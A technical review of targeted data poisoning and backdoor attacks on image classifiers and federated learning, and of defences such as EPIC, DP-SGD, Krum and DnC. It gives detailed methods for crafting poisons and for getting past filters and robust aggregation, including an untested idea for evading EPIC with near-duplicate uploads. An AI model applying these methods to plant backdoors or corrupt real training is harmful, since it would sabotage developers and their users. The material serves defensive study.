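A constructed example with two-entry gradients shows how a small minority of poisons can reverse that sign. The gradient of the mislabelled target points in the direction (1, 0). The average clean gradient is (−0.005, 0.1), which is nearly perpendicular to the target's but works slightly against the attacker. The average poison gradient is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the target's.

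If q is the poisons' share of the data, the first entry of the overall average is

0.8q − 0.005(1 − q)

This is positive once q exceeds 0.005/0.805, or about 0.6%. Each step then lowers the attacker's loss a little, if it isn't too long. When q is 1%, the average gradient is about (0.003, 0.105), and its cosine to the clean average is still 0.997, so a defender who inspected only the average of a large batch would see hardly any change.

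The individual poisons are easier to spot because each has a gradient about ten times as long as the average clean gradient. A length test would find them, but a direction test that removed only gradients with a negative cosine to the clean average would not, because their cosine is 0.56.

If the developer clips every gradient to a length of 0.1, the clean ones stay practically unchanged, but the average poison becomes (0.08, 0.06). The attack is still possible, but the share of poison it needs rises almost tenfold, to 0.005/0.085, or about 5.9%.

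Suppose a screen also rejects any gradient whose cosine similarity to the clean average is below 0.9. The best gradient the attacker can then send is about (0.039, 0.092), and the attacker must poison about 11% of the data. Poisons that pass both tests still help the attacker, but each contributes less. How much data a real attack must poison depends on how strongly the clean data opposes the chosen error and whether small pixel changes can produce the required gradient.

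### Results on networks trained from scratch

Geiping and colleagues tested the objectives within the same procedure, so that any differences in the results came from what each poison had to match. They drew ten random combinations of target, adversarial label and images to alter, then trained eight new networks on each poisoned dataset. They counted a success only if the network gave the target the adversarial label. The poisons made up 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images. They also ran the complete *MetaPoison* attack.

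| Attack | Success on a 6-layer network (ε = 32) | Success on ResNet-18 (ε = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye objective | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| *MetaPoison* | 35.00% (with ε = 16) | 42.50% |

Placing the average of the features on the target worked almost as well as matching gradients in the shallow network, but hardly worked at all in the deeper one. The derivation would lead us to expect this, since a deeper network has more layers whose gradients the feature objectives don't control. The pixel limit was also tighter for the deeper network, however, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

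The success rate was lower on Schwarzschild and co-authors' standard benchmark, which allows half as much change per pixel. Poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of 100 cases against another ResNet-18, but in only 8% against VGG11, a network of a different design. Crafting them on six networks of three designs raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%, while the rate against ResNet-18 stayed similar at 49%. Aghakhani and colleagues report that their Bullseye attack outperformed gradient matching on the benchmark's larger dataset, TinyImageNet, where it had the highest success rate, 44%, even though they had designed it for transfer learning.

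On the full ImageNet dataset of more than a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images with ε = 8 made a ResNet-18 misclassify the target in 80% of cases. Each ImageNet case had only one training run, so this estimate is less certain than the CIFAR-10 figures. Crafting the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more with *MetaPoison*.

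The researchers also uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. They crafted the poisons on a ResNet-18, with a larger limit of 32 on the change to each pixel. The adversarial label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but it came first in only one.

Losing some of the poisons did less harm to the attack, which still worked in all five trials when the victim used a random half of the poisoned ImageNet data. Adding targets weakened it considerably, because the poisons then have to match several unrelated gradients. When the attacker could alter 1% of CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and about 36% for four.

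### Poisons that look normal in feature space

A feature-collision poison carries the label of its base image but lies among images of the target's class in feature space, and a defender can exploit this mismatch. The Deep k-NN filter removes images whose labels differ from those of most of their nearest neighbours in feature space. Aghakhani and colleagues found that it could stop their Bullseye attack completely by removing 5% of the training data, though only about a fifth of the removed images were poisons. The filter can fail if the poisons outnumber the images of the target's true class, because the poisons then become one another's neighbours.

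Gradient-matched poisons don't gather around the target in this way, since their features are spread out much like those of clean images. Geiping and colleagues tested them against a filter that removes the most unusual images. They had altered 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one class, or 4% of CIFAR-10.

| Share of the class removed | Poisons removed by the filter | Poisons removed by random choice |
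|---|---|---|
| 10% (500 images) | 248 | 200 |
| 20% (1,000 images) | 467 | 400 |

After the filter removed a fifth of the class, more than 1,500 poisons still remained in the dataset. The test was hard for the filter because poisons made up 40% of the class and so helped to determine what counted as usual. With 500 poisons, the share would have been 10%.

This experiment does not show whether the poisons would pass a gradient screen. Two images can have similar features but very different gradients if the network's loss is low on one and high on the other, or if their derivatives in the lower layers differ.

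### From one target to a trigger

Gradient matching as described so far changes the model's prediction for one known image. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) extended it to backdoors. It replaced the target's gradient with the average gradient of many images from one class, each with a small colourful patch added and each given the adversarial label. To make the poisons, the attacker adjusts the pixels of images from the adversarial class until their average gradient points in the same direction.

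The trigger patch never appears in the training data, so inspecting the data can't reveal it. An earlier attack by Saha and co-authors also hid the trigger, using feature collision, but it worked only when the attacker knew the pretrained model and the victim kept that model fixed.

Souri and colleagues made two further changes. They altered the images with the largest gradients in the attacker's clean network, reasoning that these influence training most. They also paused the crafting at intervals, retrained the attacker's network on the current poisons, and continued from the new parameters. This retraining narrows the gap in the theory above because it aligns the gradients for a model that has already seen poisoned data. Together, the two changes raised the success rate by more than 250%.

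With 500 altered images in CIFAR-10 and ε = 16, the backdoor worked on 85% of patched test images in a ResNet-18, 73% in a MobileNetV2 and 75% in a VGG11. With only 50 altered images, it worked on 25% of patched test images in the ResNet-18. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than half a percentage point.

A norm test is more likely to catch poisons made from images with large gradients. But those images had large gradients before the attacker altered them, probably because they are unusual or difficult examples of their class. A developer who removed every such image would also lose some of the examples that could teach the model most. Souri and colleagues chose these images for their effect on training and did not try to hide them from a norm test.

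### Targets that change their appearance

In most of these experiments, the attacker has the exact image that the model will later classify. In practice, a physical object such as a bag on a luggage belt would appear at a new angle and in different light. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of viewing angle with photographs of cars taken from all around. When the attacker had only one photograph, gradient matching worked mainly on views from similar angles and rarely on others.

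More photographs helped. With ten views of the car, matching the direction of the gradient succeeded on 82.40% of unseen views in a ResNet-18 and 30.38% in a small convolutional network. Chen and colleagues thought that the method lost strength by ignoring length. A mislabelled target has a long gradient, while a correctly labelled image usually has a short one, so a poison can point in the right direction and still be too weak to outweigh the clean data. They multiplied the cosine objective by the squared distance between the two gradients:

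‖∇L_poison − ∇L_target‖² · (1 − cos(∇L_poison, ∇L_target))

Here ∇L_poison is the average gradient of the poisons, and ∇L_target is the average gradient of the ten mislabelled views. Success rose to 90.13% in the ResNet-18 and 76.48% in the small network. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 48.41% to 56.16%.

The improvement makes the attack more reliable but harder to conceal. Poison gradients with larger norms have more effect on the model, but they also differ more from the gradients of correctly labelled images, and clipping removes more of their advantage.

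The attack's success also depends on guessing how the developer prepares the images. Chen and colleagues found that matching only the direction of the gradients succeeded 12.14% of the time when the attacker simulated random crops and flips that the developer didn't use, and 38.76% of the time when the developer used them but the attacker didn't simulate them.

Saving all the training images as JPEG files weakened the attack even more. It cut the success rate of Chen and colleagues' stronger attack from 90.13% to 0.07%, though the model's accuracy fell from 91.99% to 83.60%. Reducing the number of distinct colour values cut the success rate to 2.48% with an accuracy of 89.28%, while blurring the images made almost no difference. JPEG compression and colour reduction remove much of the fine pixel pattern that produces the matched gradient, without examining any gradients. However, the attack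 did not account for compression when optimising the pixels. An attacker who expected compression could try to include it in the crafting procedure, as Geiping and colleagues did with crops and flips, so the near-zero success rate may not hold against an adaptive attack.

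## Finding gradient-matched poisons by their isolation: EPIC

Filters that look for unusual features miss most gradient-matched poisons, but Yang and colleagues argue that the most harmful ones have gradients unlike those of the rest of their class, because they imitate the target's gradient. Their defence, EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), removes images with isolated gradients during training. It needs no trusted data because it compares each image only with others with the same label.

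### A minority of poisons can do the work

Yang and colleagues trained networks on different combinations of 500 poisons, looking for the smallest subset that made the attack succeed. They call the images in this subset effective poisons. The attack works with these alone and fails without them. In a gradient matching attack on a network trained from scratch, about 8% of the poisons, or 40 images, were effective. In a Bullseye attack on transfer learning, about 90% were. Both figures are estimates, because 500 images have too many subsets to test them all.

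The researchers attribute the low share to the limit on pixel changes. The loss is fairly smooth around many images, so a small change to their pixels barely changes the gradient's direction. Only an image near a sharp region of the loss can be made to closely match the target's gradient. In transfer learning, a poison has to match only the gradient of the final layer, which has far fewer entries, so most images can be used as poisons.

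Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, later plotted the loss around individual poisons. They found that an effective poison has a higher loss than slightly different versions of the same picture.

### Why effective poisons do not cluster

Yang and colleagues found that, after the first few epochs, the gradients of effective poisons with the same target had little in common, even as they grew more similar to the target's gradient. They attribute this to each poison starting from a different base image and moving towards the target's gradient along its own path. Each poison therefore leaves its class without joining a new group.

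This is possible only if each poison's gradient matches the target's loosely. If every poison's gradient had a cosine of 0.9 with the target's, any two of them would have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. If instead 40 poison gradients of equal length each have a cosine of only 0.3 with the target's and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between any two is 0.3², or 0.09, so they are nearly perpendicular. But when the gradients are added, the part they share grows much faster than the unrelated parts, and the sum has a cosine of about 0.89 with the target's gradient. The gradient-matching objective depends only on this sum, so it doesn't push the poisons' gradients to be similar to each other.

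### Removing images that represent only themselves

EPIC looks for isolation by choosing medoids, which are real examples that serve as the centres of clusters. It works as follows:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period, so that the effective poisons have time to separate from their class.
2. Compute an approximate gradient gᵢ for every image.
3. In each class, choose a set S of medoids, a fixed number that makes up 10–30% of the data.
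4. Assign every image to the nearest medoid in its class.
5. Delete each medoid to which no other image was assigned.
6. Train on the remaining images for a few epochs, then return to step 2.

The warm-up lasted 10, 20 or 30 epochs when medoids made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. In a 200-epoch run, the deletion step came every 10 epochs.

The medoids should minimise the total distance from each image to its nearest medoid:

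Σᵢ min over j in S of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so EPIC adds medoids one at a time, always choosing the image that reduces the total most. For example, if each gradient were a single number and four images had gradients 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, the best two medoids would be the images at 0.1 and 5. The image at 5 would represent only itself, so EPIC would delete it. If there were another image at 5.1, the two outliers would share a medoid and both would stay.

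Full gradients have millions of entries and change at every step, so EPIC instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer. This is Wᵀ(p − e_y) in the notation used above for feature collision. For a given label, it depends on the image only through the predicted probabilities p, so in practice EPIC deletes images whose predicted probabilities are unusual among images of the same class.

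This also helps explain why filters on high loss or low confidence do badly. Suppose the network mistakes 200 cats for dogs, giving each a similar set of probabilities. All 200 have a high loss, but they form a cluster, so EPIC keeps them. A poison labelled "cat" might have a lower loss and an unusual split of probability between airplane and frog, with no other cat nearby. A loss filter would delete the 200 cats before the poison. The filters that Yang and colleagues tried removed more clean images than EPIC did and still failed to eliminate the effective poisons. At different stages of training, those poisons could lie inside their own class, inside the target's class or between the two.

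The paper also proves a limit on how much the deletions can harm training:

L(θₜ) ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ L(θ₀) + ρ(2G − ρ)/(2μ)

Here L is the training loss, t the number of steps, η the learning rate and G the largest gradient norm. The proof assumes that the squared gradient norm is always at least 2μ times the loss. The number ρ is the largest change that deleting images causes in the norm of the full gradient. If ρ is small, the second term is small, and training can reduce the loss almost as far as it would on all the data. The theorem does not guarantee that the deleted images include the poisons.

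### Results against gradient matching and other attacks

The main test used 100 poisoned copies of CIFAR-10, each with a different target and 500 altered images in which pixel values could change by at most 8. After 200 epochs of training from scratch, gradient matching had succeeded for 45% of the targets without a defence and for 1% with EPIC. EPIC lowered test accuracy from 94.95% to 90.26%, which means about 470 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Whether the protection justifies those mistakes depends on what the attacker could do with a single misclassified image.

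Yang and colleagues also compared EPIC with other defences against the same attack. Two of these examine features instead of gradients. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features vary most and removes the images that lie far out along it. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect.

| Defence, 200 epochs | Attack success rate | Test accuracy |
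|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% |
| DP-SGD | 2% | 80.71% |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.50% |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.0% | 89.71% |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.05% |

DP-SGD stopped the attack about as well as EPIC but lowered accuracy by about 12 points more than EPIC did with 10% medoids. DP-SGD's clipping and noise affect every image, whereas EPIC trains normally on the images it keeps. Choosing more medoids makes the clusters smaller, so more clean images end up in clusters of their own and EPIC deletes them too.

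The closest competitor was adversarial poisoning, which creates new poisons during training and teaches the network to resist them. In a shorter run of 40 epochs, it reduced the attack's success rate to 1% with an accuracy of 90.67%, compared with 2.7% and 90.92% for EPIC with 10% medoids. It took about two hours, while EPIC took 22 minutes.

EPIC cut the Sleeper Agent backdoor's success rate from 78.54% to 11.55%, with a model accuracy of 88.28%. Its most convincing result was in transfer learning, where it cut the Bullseye attack's success rate from 86% to 1% without reducing accuracy.

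These averages over preset targets may understate how often a selective attacker could succeed. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes 72,000 gradient-matching attacks and finds that success varies strongly with the target. Images that a clean network classifies correctly throughout training are much harder to attack than those it sometimes misclassifies. An attacker who can choose would pick an easy target, so a defence that fails 1% of the time on average could fail more often in practice.

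### What other researchers found when they ran EPIC

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested EPIC against gradient matching from scratch, with the same pixel limit of 8. EPIC deleted about 19,400 of the 50,000 images but only about 58 of the 500 poisons. Deleting as many images at random would have caught about 194 poisons. By EPIC's measure, then, most gradient-matched poisons were less isolated than clean images.

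This does not refute Yang and colleagues' finding that ineffective poisons form large clusters. If only 40 poisons are effective, all of them could be among the 58, and Han and colleagues did not check whether they were. In transfer learning, where most poisons are supposed to be effective, EPIC removed 448 of the 500 Bullseye poisons and about 8,800 clean images. The counts fit the theory in both cases, but they also show how much clean data EPIC can discard to catch a few poisons.

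EPIC cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 10% in the from-scratch test, but this may overstate its effect. The Deep k-NN filter also cut the rate to 10%, after removing only 205 images, 19 of them poisons. Accuracy under that filter fell from 94.87% to 89.73%, and removing 0.4% of the data should not lower accuracy by five points. The researchers may have trained the defended networks differently from the undefended ones, in which case the filters do not account for all of the drop in attack success. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, which allowed larger pixel changes, Deep k-NN gave no protection against gradient matching.

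The two groups report conflicting results on TinyImageNet. Yang and colleagues found that EPIC reduced the Bullseye attack's success rate from 40% to 0% in ten trials. In 20 trials by Han and colleagues, the success rate stayed at 30% and accuracy fell from 61.53% to 55.69%. Both samples are small, but if the true success rate under EPIC were 30%, the attack would fail in all ten trials only about 3% of the time. Differences in how the groups set up the defence are a more likely explanation than chance.

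EPIC's good accuracy in transfer learning also depended on an unusual setting. Yang and colleagues retrained the final layer on the same 50,000 images that had trained the feature extractor. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, used 500 new images, as earlier work on these attacks had done. EPIC still stopped every attack, but accuracy dropped from 89.45% to between 70% and 74% with 10% medoids, and to below 33% with 30%. Developers often use transfer learning because they have little data, so they can't spare many images.

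De Gaspari and colleagues also found that gradient-matched poisons clustered together, rather than being isolated, when each image was described by the mean and variance of the activity in the extractor's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. The poisons lay almost on top of the target's class. After removing images that were closer to another class than to their own, the attack success rate was 3.33% and accuracy was 89.39%. Han and colleagues likewise caught 482 of the 500 gradient-matched poisons by their similarity to two known ones, using features from a separate network and 20 verified clean images. Their method requires someone to find two poisons first, which is hard when the images look normal.

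### Defences that alter the images instead

Liu and colleagues, who also developed EPIC, have tried to destroy the matched gradient without finding the poisons, by adding noise to every training image. Part of the noise is fixed and as large as possible without changing the network's predictions, and part is random and changes at every step. With a pixel limit of 16, both this method and EPIC with 10% medoids reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 75% to 0% in 20 trials, but accuracy was higher with the noise (91.52%) than with EPIC (90.04%). Sleeper Agent had a success rate of 9.10% against EPIC with 20% medoids and 21.52% against the noise, but accuracy was again lower with EPIC (86.21%) than with the noise (89.76%).

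*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) rebuilds each image from a limited set of learned codes, which removes most of the fine changes an attacker has made. In its tests, this gave near-perfect protection against gradient matching and a backdoor attack called Narcissus. With EPIC, 10–42% of attacks succeeded and accuracy fell to as low as 81.95%. With simple JPEG compression, at most 1.78% of attacks succeeded.

A diffusion model can also clean images by adding noise and then removing it. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) reports that gradient matching had a success rate of 9% after this treatment, with an accuracy of 86.5%. With the friendly noise of Liu and colleagues, the figures were 8% and 87.6%, so denoising had no clear advantage in that comparison.

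### The adaptive attack that Yang and colleagues did not test

EPIC keeps any image that shares a cluster with another, so Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker would try to make effective poisons that cluster together. They argue that forcing several poisons to follow similar gradients throughout training would take too much computation and might weaken the attack. They also think that starting from similar base images would not be enough, because small differences between images can lead to very different gradients. They do not test these arguments, and they leave a more careful choice of base images to future work.

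Evading EPIC may be easier than the standard tests suggest, because they let the attacker alter existing images but not add any. An effective poison needs only one close companion to survive the deletion step, and EPIC judges closeness by patterns of predicted probabilities rather than the gradients of every layer. An attacker who can add images to the training set could upload each poison twice with tiny differences. The two copies would have nearly the same gradient, so each could serve as the other's companion. A developer could search for near-duplicates, but that is a separate defence.

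Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, addressed the choice of base images, though not to defeat EPIC. They generate base images with a diffusion model, steering it so that each image's gradient points towards the target's, then alter the images further with ordinary gradient matching. With only 50 poisons in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 20% for gradient matching on ordinary photographs. It still succeeded half the time against either spectral signatures or DP-SGD with settings chosen to preserve accuracy.

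If each poison matches the target more closely by itself, the poisons should also be closer to one another, which would protect them from EPIC. But the researchers did not test EPIC in these experiments or report how similar the poisons' gradients were to one another. None of the later studies described here used poisons designed to form the clusters that EPIC keeps, so EPIC's success against gradient matching is evidence only about attackers who did not plan for it.

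## Malicious updates kept within the spread of honest ones

A malicious client in federated learning writes its update directly, so it can plan for a defence more easily than an attacker who alters training images. Several attacks get past robust aggregation by keeping a harmful shift within the natural spread of honest updates.

### Three rules that look for outliers

Suppose n clients submit updates and the server expects at most m of them to be malicious. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours and uses only the update with the lowest total. The trimmed mean drops the m largest and m smallest values of each coordinate (each entry of the update) and averages the rest. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate. All three rules assume that a malicious update has to be an outlier to do harm. Krum would not select an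 outlier, because its distance from its neighbours would give it a high total. The trimmed mean would drop its extreme values, and the median would hardly move, since it depends on the order of the values and not on how extreme they are.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that a malicious update with many coordinates can get past Krum by staying close to the honest ones overall while one coordinate is far off. The paper's remedy, Bulyan, uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then takes a trimmed mean of that set. It needs at least 4m + 3 clients to tolerate m malicious ones.

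### Shifting every coordinate a little

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, did the opposite and made a small change to every coordinate. They studied workers (clients) who train on random portions of the same dataset, which should make honest updates similar and outliers easy to find. They assumed that the honest values of coordinate j follow a normal distribution with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. The attacker:

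1. trains honestly on the corrupt workers' own data and estimates μⱼ and σⱼ from the results;
2. chooses a number z;
3. submits μⱼ + zσⱼ in every coordinate, from every corrupt worker.

The attacker never needs to see an honest worker's update. To choose z, Baruch and colleagues ask how far out the malicious value can lie and still become the median. A majority of workers must be at that value or beyond it, so the attacker needs

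s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

honest workers who happen to lie further out. With 50 workers, 24 of them corrupt, a majority is 26 and s is 2. An early version of the paper divides 50 − 2 by 50, gets 0.96, and reads z = 1.75 from a table of the normal distribution. But the two workers further out must come from the 26 honest ones. The correct fraction is therefore 24/26, or about 0.923, which gives z ≈ 1.43.

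At z = 1.75, on average only one of the 26 honest workers lies beyond the malicious value. At z = 1.43 the average is two, though about 40% of coordinates have fewer than two by chance. The attacker loses little in those coordinates, because the 24 identical high values still push the median up among the highest honest ones.

A shift of this size does harm when workers disagree strongly. If the honest values of a coordinate average −0.2σ, adding one standard deviation turns the average into +0.8σ, and the parameter moves the wrong way. The published abstract of *A Little Is Enough* gives high variance between workers' gradients as the condition for the attack. Baruch and colleagues measured the harm by shifting every worker's gradients, with no defence in place. A shift of one standard deviation cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.6% to 20.9%, but on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, only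 from 96.1% to 82.4%. They think workers agree more on the easier task, which gives the attacker a smaller range to shift gradients within.

### Why the defences did worse than plain averaging

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, a fifth of the 51 workers were corrupt and z was 1. The table compares the reported losses with the shift that each rule should pass on. The shifts are calculated for ten corrupt workers and independent, normally distributed honest values. The shift for Bulyan also assumes that all ten malicious updates survive its first stage.

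| Aggregation rule | Calculated shift of the result | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2σ | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% |
| Krum | 1σ | 66% |

The drops must be relative to the undisturbed accuracy of 59.6%, so Bulyan's 52% drop leaves the model with about 29% accuracy. This result is the basis for the paper's headline claim that 20% of workers can halve a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy.

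Averaging dilutes the attack because it combines the ten malicious updates with 41 honest ones. The trimmed mean in these experiments kept the 31 values nearest the median. The malicious values, placed at 1σ, pull the median up to about 0.3σ, which leaves them closer to it than half the honest values are. The rule therefore keeps all ten and discards about 20 honest values.

Krum fails for the same reason as the distance test in the earlier example. If D is the sum of the σⱼ², the expected squared distance is 2D between two honest updates and (1 + z²)D between a malicious update and an honest one. The second distance is no larger than the first when z is at most 1. The malicious updates are also identical, so each has several neighbours at distance zero. Krum therefore tends to pick one of them, and it lost 33% of its accuracy even with 5% of the workers corrupt.

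These experiments used a z well above the value given by the paper's own formula. With ten corrupt workers out of 51, the attacker would need 16 honest workers further from the mean than its own updates, which gives a z of only about 0.28. The attack can evidently do harm without fully controlling the median. Its success does not make plain averaging a sensible choice, since a single client can move an average anywhere by sending huge numbers.

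One reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, asked whether its message was a tautology, since defences naturally fail when their assumptions do not hold. That is a fair objection to the theory, but a developer who relies on Krum needs to know whether ordinary image training satisfies those assumptions, and in these experiments it apparently did not.

Baruch and colleagues also built a backdoor version. The attacker trains a model on images with a bright 5 × 5 square in one corner, penalises each parameter's distance from the honest mean relative to its normal variation, and then forces every parameter into the range μⱼ ± zσⱼ. With 12 of 51 workers corrupt and z only 0.2, the backdoor worked on 80.7% of marked CIFAR-10 images under the trimmed mean, 84.3% under Bulyan and 95.1% under Krum, compared with 7.3% under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 8 points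 under the three defences, which a developer might notice if they knew what accuracy to expect.

### Using all the room between honest updates

The formula for z yields small shifts when attackers are few. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), looked instead for the largest shift that keeps a malicious update as close to the honest ones as they are to each other. They write the malicious update as

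u_mal = b + γp

where b is the average of the honest updates the attacker knows, p is a fixed harmful direction and γ is the size of the shift. An attacker who cannot see other clients' updates computes honest ones from the malicious clients' data. Min-Max chooses the largest γ for which

max over i of ‖u_mal − uᵢ‖ ≤ max over i, j of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖

so the malicious update is no further from any honest one than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum limits the total squared distance instead:

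Σᵢ ‖u_mal − uᵢ‖² ≤ max over i of Σⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

The attacker finds γ by trial and error, raising it if the condition holds and lowering it if not, in smaller and smaller steps. All the malicious clients then send the same update.

Min-Max allows a considerable shift, about √D long by the same calculation as for Krum, which comes to 1 in the earlier example with a million parameters. Min-Sum allows slightly less. The gap between the two widens when a few honest clients have unusual data, because the limit for Min-Max depends only on the two honest clients whose updates are farthest apart.

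A shift of length √D, spread evenly over the coordinates, moves each by one standard deviation. The formula from *A Little Is Enough* gives a z of only 0.25 for ten malicious clients out of 50, or 0.47 in its early version. The difference in shift size probably explains much of the gap between the results in the next table, which covers AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Ten of the 50 clients were malicious, and the attacker knew neither the server's rule nor the honest updates.

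| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | Points lost to *A Little Is Enough* | Points lost to Min-Max | Points lost to Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5% | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| AFA | 66.8% | 5.5 | 22.2 | 16.0 |

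Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum would select. AFA discards updates whose cosine similarity to a weighted average of all the updates is unusual. It was the most robust rule here, except against an attacker who knew about it. Attacks tailored to the server's rule caused a drop of 46.8 points under AFA and between 34.6 and 45.0 points under the others. An older attack that also assumes knowledge of the rule, from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020), caused drops of between 6.1 and 19.8 points.

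The damage also depends on the direction in which the malicious update is moved. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried moving it against the honest average, against the average's signs alone, and in proportion to each coordinate's standard deviation. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the first two lowered accuracy by 14.2 and 16.3 points, and the third by 36.8. Attackers can find the best direction beforehand by simulating a small federation on their own data.

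Results also vary a lot between tasks. On MNIST, Min-Max and Min-Sum lowered the median's accuracy by at most 3.4 points in the same setting, and Min-Max lowered Krum's by only 0.7. On shopping records, the small noise of *A Little Is Enough* raised Krum's accuracy by 17.7 points. The damage was worst on handwriting from 3,400 real people, whose updates vary widely. Min-Max lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy on that task from 86.6% to 7.1%.

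Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a defence called DnC (divide-and-conquer), which applies spectral signatures to client updates. It removes the updates that lie furthest along the direction of greatest variation, which can expose a shift that a distance test misses. In the example with D = 1, ten identical malicious clients out of 50 create a variance of about 0.16 along their shift, while the honest clients' variation produces about 0.02 in any other direction. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the worst loss was 36.8 points under the best of the older rules and 6.1 under DnC, even against an attack designed for DnC. But its guarantee requires clients to have similar data.

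*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also relies on malicious updates being more alike than honest ones. The server groups updates that are close together along the two directions of greatest variation, then uses a few clients known to be honest to decide which group to keep. The method is designed to counter attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to earn trust.

### Finding out whether the server accepted an update

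Min-Max assumes that the server will accept whatever lies among the honest updates. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, let the attacker check. A server need not tell clients which updates it used, but it sends them the new shared model, and a backdoor in that model suggests that a malicious update got through. In each round, their attack, CHAMP:

1. divides the malicious client's data into six parts and adds backdoored images to three of them;
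2. trains a reference model on each part, then a simple classifier that separates backdoored from clean models by their outputs on images with the trigger;
3. applies the classifier to the shared model's outputs on such images and records the share v that look backdoored;
4. sets α to 1 minus the average of v over the last few rounds and trains the malicious update on

L = L_backdoor + α · L_distance

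where L_distance measures how far the malicious model has moved from the last shared model. When the backdoor seems absent, α rises and the attacker stays closer to the shared model. When it seems present, α falls and the attacker concentrates on the backdoor. The researchers also tried using the backdoor's success rate as the signal. That version got past the defences too, but it stayed too cautious afterwards, because the success rate remained low for a while after the server had begun to accept the updates.

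The tests used ten clients with similar data. One client was malicious, and all ten took part in every round. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 pixel square. The table shows attack success rates for ordinary backdoor poisoning and for CHAMP.

| Aggregation rule | Clothing, ordinary | Clothing, CHAMP | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CHAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
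| Bulyan | 0% | 96.1% | 0.8% | 82.1% |
| AlignIns | 0.2% | 98.4% | 2.5% | 33.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| Median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |

AlignIns keeps updates whose direction agrees with that of the last shared model. Like Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, it selects whole updates. All four rules stopped ordinary poisoning almost completely but did badly against CHAMP. Krum is especially vulnerable because a malicious model it selects becomes the shared model, so an attacker who stays close to the shared model in the next round is staying close to their own earlier model. The median and the trimmed mean never adopt a whole update, so they dilute the backdoor and also make the signal that CHAMP uses less clear.

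These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success. For each defence, McGaughey and colleagues report the best of three distance measures, but an attacker who didn't know which defence was in use couldn't choose the measure to suit it. With cosine similarity, CHAMP succeeded less than 4% of the time on CIFAR-10 against Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan. Another of the measures, the Huber loss, worked well against all three, so an attacker would still have a reasonable chance of picking an effective one. The baseline is also an attacker who made no attempt to hide, rather than the backdoor from *A Little Is Enough*.

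### Working at the edge of what the defence accepts

Zhao, Shi and colleagues, in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (2026), describe each defence by its boundary. A hard boundary excludes every update outside it, while a soft one gives doubtful updates less weight. Their attack, BAPerturb, treats the shared update from the previous round as the centre of the accepted region. For a hard boundary, it looks for a gradient g that is close to the centre c in direction but at least a distance M away:

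cos(g, c) ≥ cos θ and ‖g − c‖ ≥ M

The attacker then flips the signs of some of the gradient's entries and submits the result. If the defence uses a soft boundary, the attacker starts from a gradient that would receive a chosen weight. The attacker therefore has to know or guess which kind of defence the server uses.

The experiments were more demanding than the earlier ones. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST tests used 1,000 clients, and the server drew only 10% of them in each of 2,000 rounds, so malicious clients could not attack in every round. Zhao and colleagues call the model's error rate the attack success rate. With ten classes, random guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

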